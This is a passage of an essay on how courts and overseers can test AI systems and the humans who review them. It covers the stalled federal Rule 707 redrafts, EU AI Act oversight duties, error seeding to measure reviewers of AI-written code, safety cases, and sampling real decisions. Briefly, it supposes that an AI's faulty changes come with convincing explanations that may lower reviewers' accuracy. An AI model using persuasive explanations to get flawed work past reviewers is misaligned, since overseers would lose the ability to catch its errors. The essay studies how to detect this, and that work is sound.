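The committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" covered far too much. Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. In written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence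 Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), another critic argued that machines need their own standards, since readers would otherwise have to work out how rules written for human experts apply to models and algorithms.

People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence, and gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of a phone. A plain copy may need no expert, but if someone then feeds the messages to an AI tool that infers who is close to whom, the output is an opinion.

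On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman records that its members preferred the middle one of three redrafts.

| Redraft | Must an expert show the judge that the AI is reliable? | Must an expert testify at trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Always | No |
| Version 2 (preferred) | Ordinarily, but other proof can suffice in exceptional circumstances | No |
| Version 3 | Always | Yes |

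The preferred version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, repeats the requirements of Rule 702 in full, and requires the side offering the evidence to give notice. Its most contentious sentence "ordinarily requires" an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence".

Morrison and colleagues would object that a court needs to know how well the system performs under the conditions of the case, not how it works. Some commenters similarly argued that unbiased validation tests could show reliability without an expert. Suppose a face-comparison program matches the defendant to a blurred security image. In one trial, the prosecution has no expert, but it has a study in which the program made one false match in 10,000 comparisons of similarly blurred images. In another, an engineer clearly explains how the program turns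 a face into a list of numbers and measures the distance between two lists, but nobody has tested the program on blurred images.

The evidence is much stronger in the first trial, but the prosecution there would have to convince the judge that the circumstances are exceptional. In the second trial, the prosecution would have the kind of witness the rule ordinarily requires. It should still lose, because the redraft separately requires reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. But a judge who has just followed a clear explanation may feel that the program must be reliable.

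The committee's draft note reduces this danger. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, but can admit it if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it is rarely wrong.

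There is also a good argument for requiring an expert, who can answer questions that a study leaves open, such as whether its blurred images resemble the one in this case, or whether the police used the program for something its developers never intended. The defence can then challenge the answers. The expert's task should be to explain and defend the tests. The redraft would be better if it required an expert to show how often the system is right in cases like this one, since "explain how" could mean either that or a description of how the network works.

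When such evidence does reach the jury, the note suggests instructing jurors that machine output can be wrong. That warning applies to every machine, so it has the same weakness as an examiner's admission that mistakes are possible. Jurors would learn more from an error rate measured in relevant tests.

The committee took the redraft to an October 2026 symposium, which was to consider whether the AI rules were necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The day after the committee's scheduled meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) described changes to the evidence rules as still under consideration. Law360 headlined its report *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that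 no version could take effect for more than three years. Until one does, a police officer like the one Bellin describes can try to present ChatGPT's conclusions to a jury.

### European duties on oversight and explanation

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems before and during use. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

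Awareness is a weak remedy. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors who came to trust an AI accepted more of its wrong diagnoses, and nothing suggests that a warning would have prevented this. Two other provisions are more concrete. Article 15 requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. This amounts to blind verification only if "separately" means that the second person doesn't know the first one's answer.

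Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't set a test for whether the explanation is faithful, so an organisation could comply in good faith with a plausible account that leaves out what mattered to the decision.

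The EU's Court of Justice came closer to such a test under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that an adequate explanation might show how far different data would have changed the result. Anyone with access to the system can check such an explanation by changing the data and running the system again, much as Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations predict a model's next answer.

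Under the original AI Act, most duties on high-risk systems were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

### Known errors in reviewers' work

Even when a law requires a human reviewer, someone has to test whether the reviewer catches anything. Airports test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Supervisors learn how many of these threats each screener catches during ordinary work, without the props and paperwork that make blind tests laborious for forensic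 laboratories.

Overseers of AI could do the same. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 software changes written by an AI, and the company has secretly planted faults in 50 of them. The reviewer finds 35 of the planted faults and 14 genuine ones. If genuine faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewer caught about 70% of both, so the number of genuine faults was probably about

$$14\times\frac{50}{35}=20$$

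and some 6 are still there. Programmers have used this method, called *error seeding*, since the 1970s. With 50 planted faults, the estimate of 70% is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The company should also count how many sound changes the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

The result depends on how realistic the planted faults are. An AI's own mistakes may come with a convincing explanation, so planted ones should too. The company could ask the model to defend each faulty change as well as it can, then show the defence to only half of the reviewers. If the reviewers who see it miss more faults without approving more sound changes, the explanations are making reviews less accurate.

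Planting errors also changes how people work. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments suggested that people who rarely find anything mostly become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. In the software example, planting 50 faults raises the share of faulty changes from 2% to 7%. This may keep the reviewer alert, but the 70% could then fall once the planting stops. The company should therefore keep planting faults, and remove every one before the software goes into use.

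### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs have written them for decades. OpenAI introduced them for its models in 2026, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and before it is released. A developer might argue, for example, that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, and support this with test results and an account of how testers tried to get the model to help.

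A good safety case makes the developer state every step of the argument, so a critic can find any weak ones. But it is also an explanation written by people who want approval, and the British military's definition requires the argument to be "compelling" as well as valid.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that about 40% of the hazards listed in it had been left "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. Haddon-Cave warned that safety cases had become a paper exercise.

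The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases have this risk built in, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She also noted that little research had tested whether safety cases work. One crash can't settle whether they do, and industries that use them may well have avoided accidents nobody heard about. The likelihood ratio depends on how often an unsafe system would get a safety case that reviewers accept, and hardly anyone has measured that.

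Developers could test reviewers by giving them several safety cases, some with a deliberately broken step or misreported test, and counting how many of the flawed ones they approve. They could also specify in advance what test result would refute a safety case, and pay a separate team to try to produce it. The FBI should have become suspicious by its fifth explanation for why Mayfield's fingerprint didn't match, and reviewers should likewise become suspicious if a developer adds a new justification every time a test goes badly.

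### Testing systems that keep changing

Overseers of AI have one great advantage over courts because an AI system can attempt thousands of problems in an afternoon, more than most laboratories could ask of one examiner. Its developer can also repeat the test with and without explanations, or with a different reviewer. The problems must be different, because running the same 100 problems 30 times shows how consistent the system is but little about how it would do on others.

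An examiner's test results probably stay informative for years, whereas a model's may be out of date at its next update. Rule 707 couldn't take effect for over three years, and today's models will have been replaced by then. Any rule that approves a particular system will become outdated in this way, but a rule that requires recent tests of the version in use can remain useful through several generations of models.

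Tests may also leave out the cases that cause trouble. Suppose a model errs on 2% of problems like those in its test and 20% of unfamiliar ones, which make up a tenth of its real work. Its overall error rate in use is

$$0.9\times2\%+0.1\times20\%=3.8\%$$

or nearly twice the tested figure. A bigger test of the same kind would only measure the 2% more precisely.

To find the other errors, the overseer can check a random sample of real decisions. A company might send 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions to people who work out the answer without seeing the AI's answer or explanation. If 38 of the AI's answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. About 100 of the 1,000 would be unfamiliar cases, enough to reveal that the model does much worse on them if someone scores them separately. This method works only where people can eventually establish the right answer. For example,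 a bank can't use it to check loan rejections, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.
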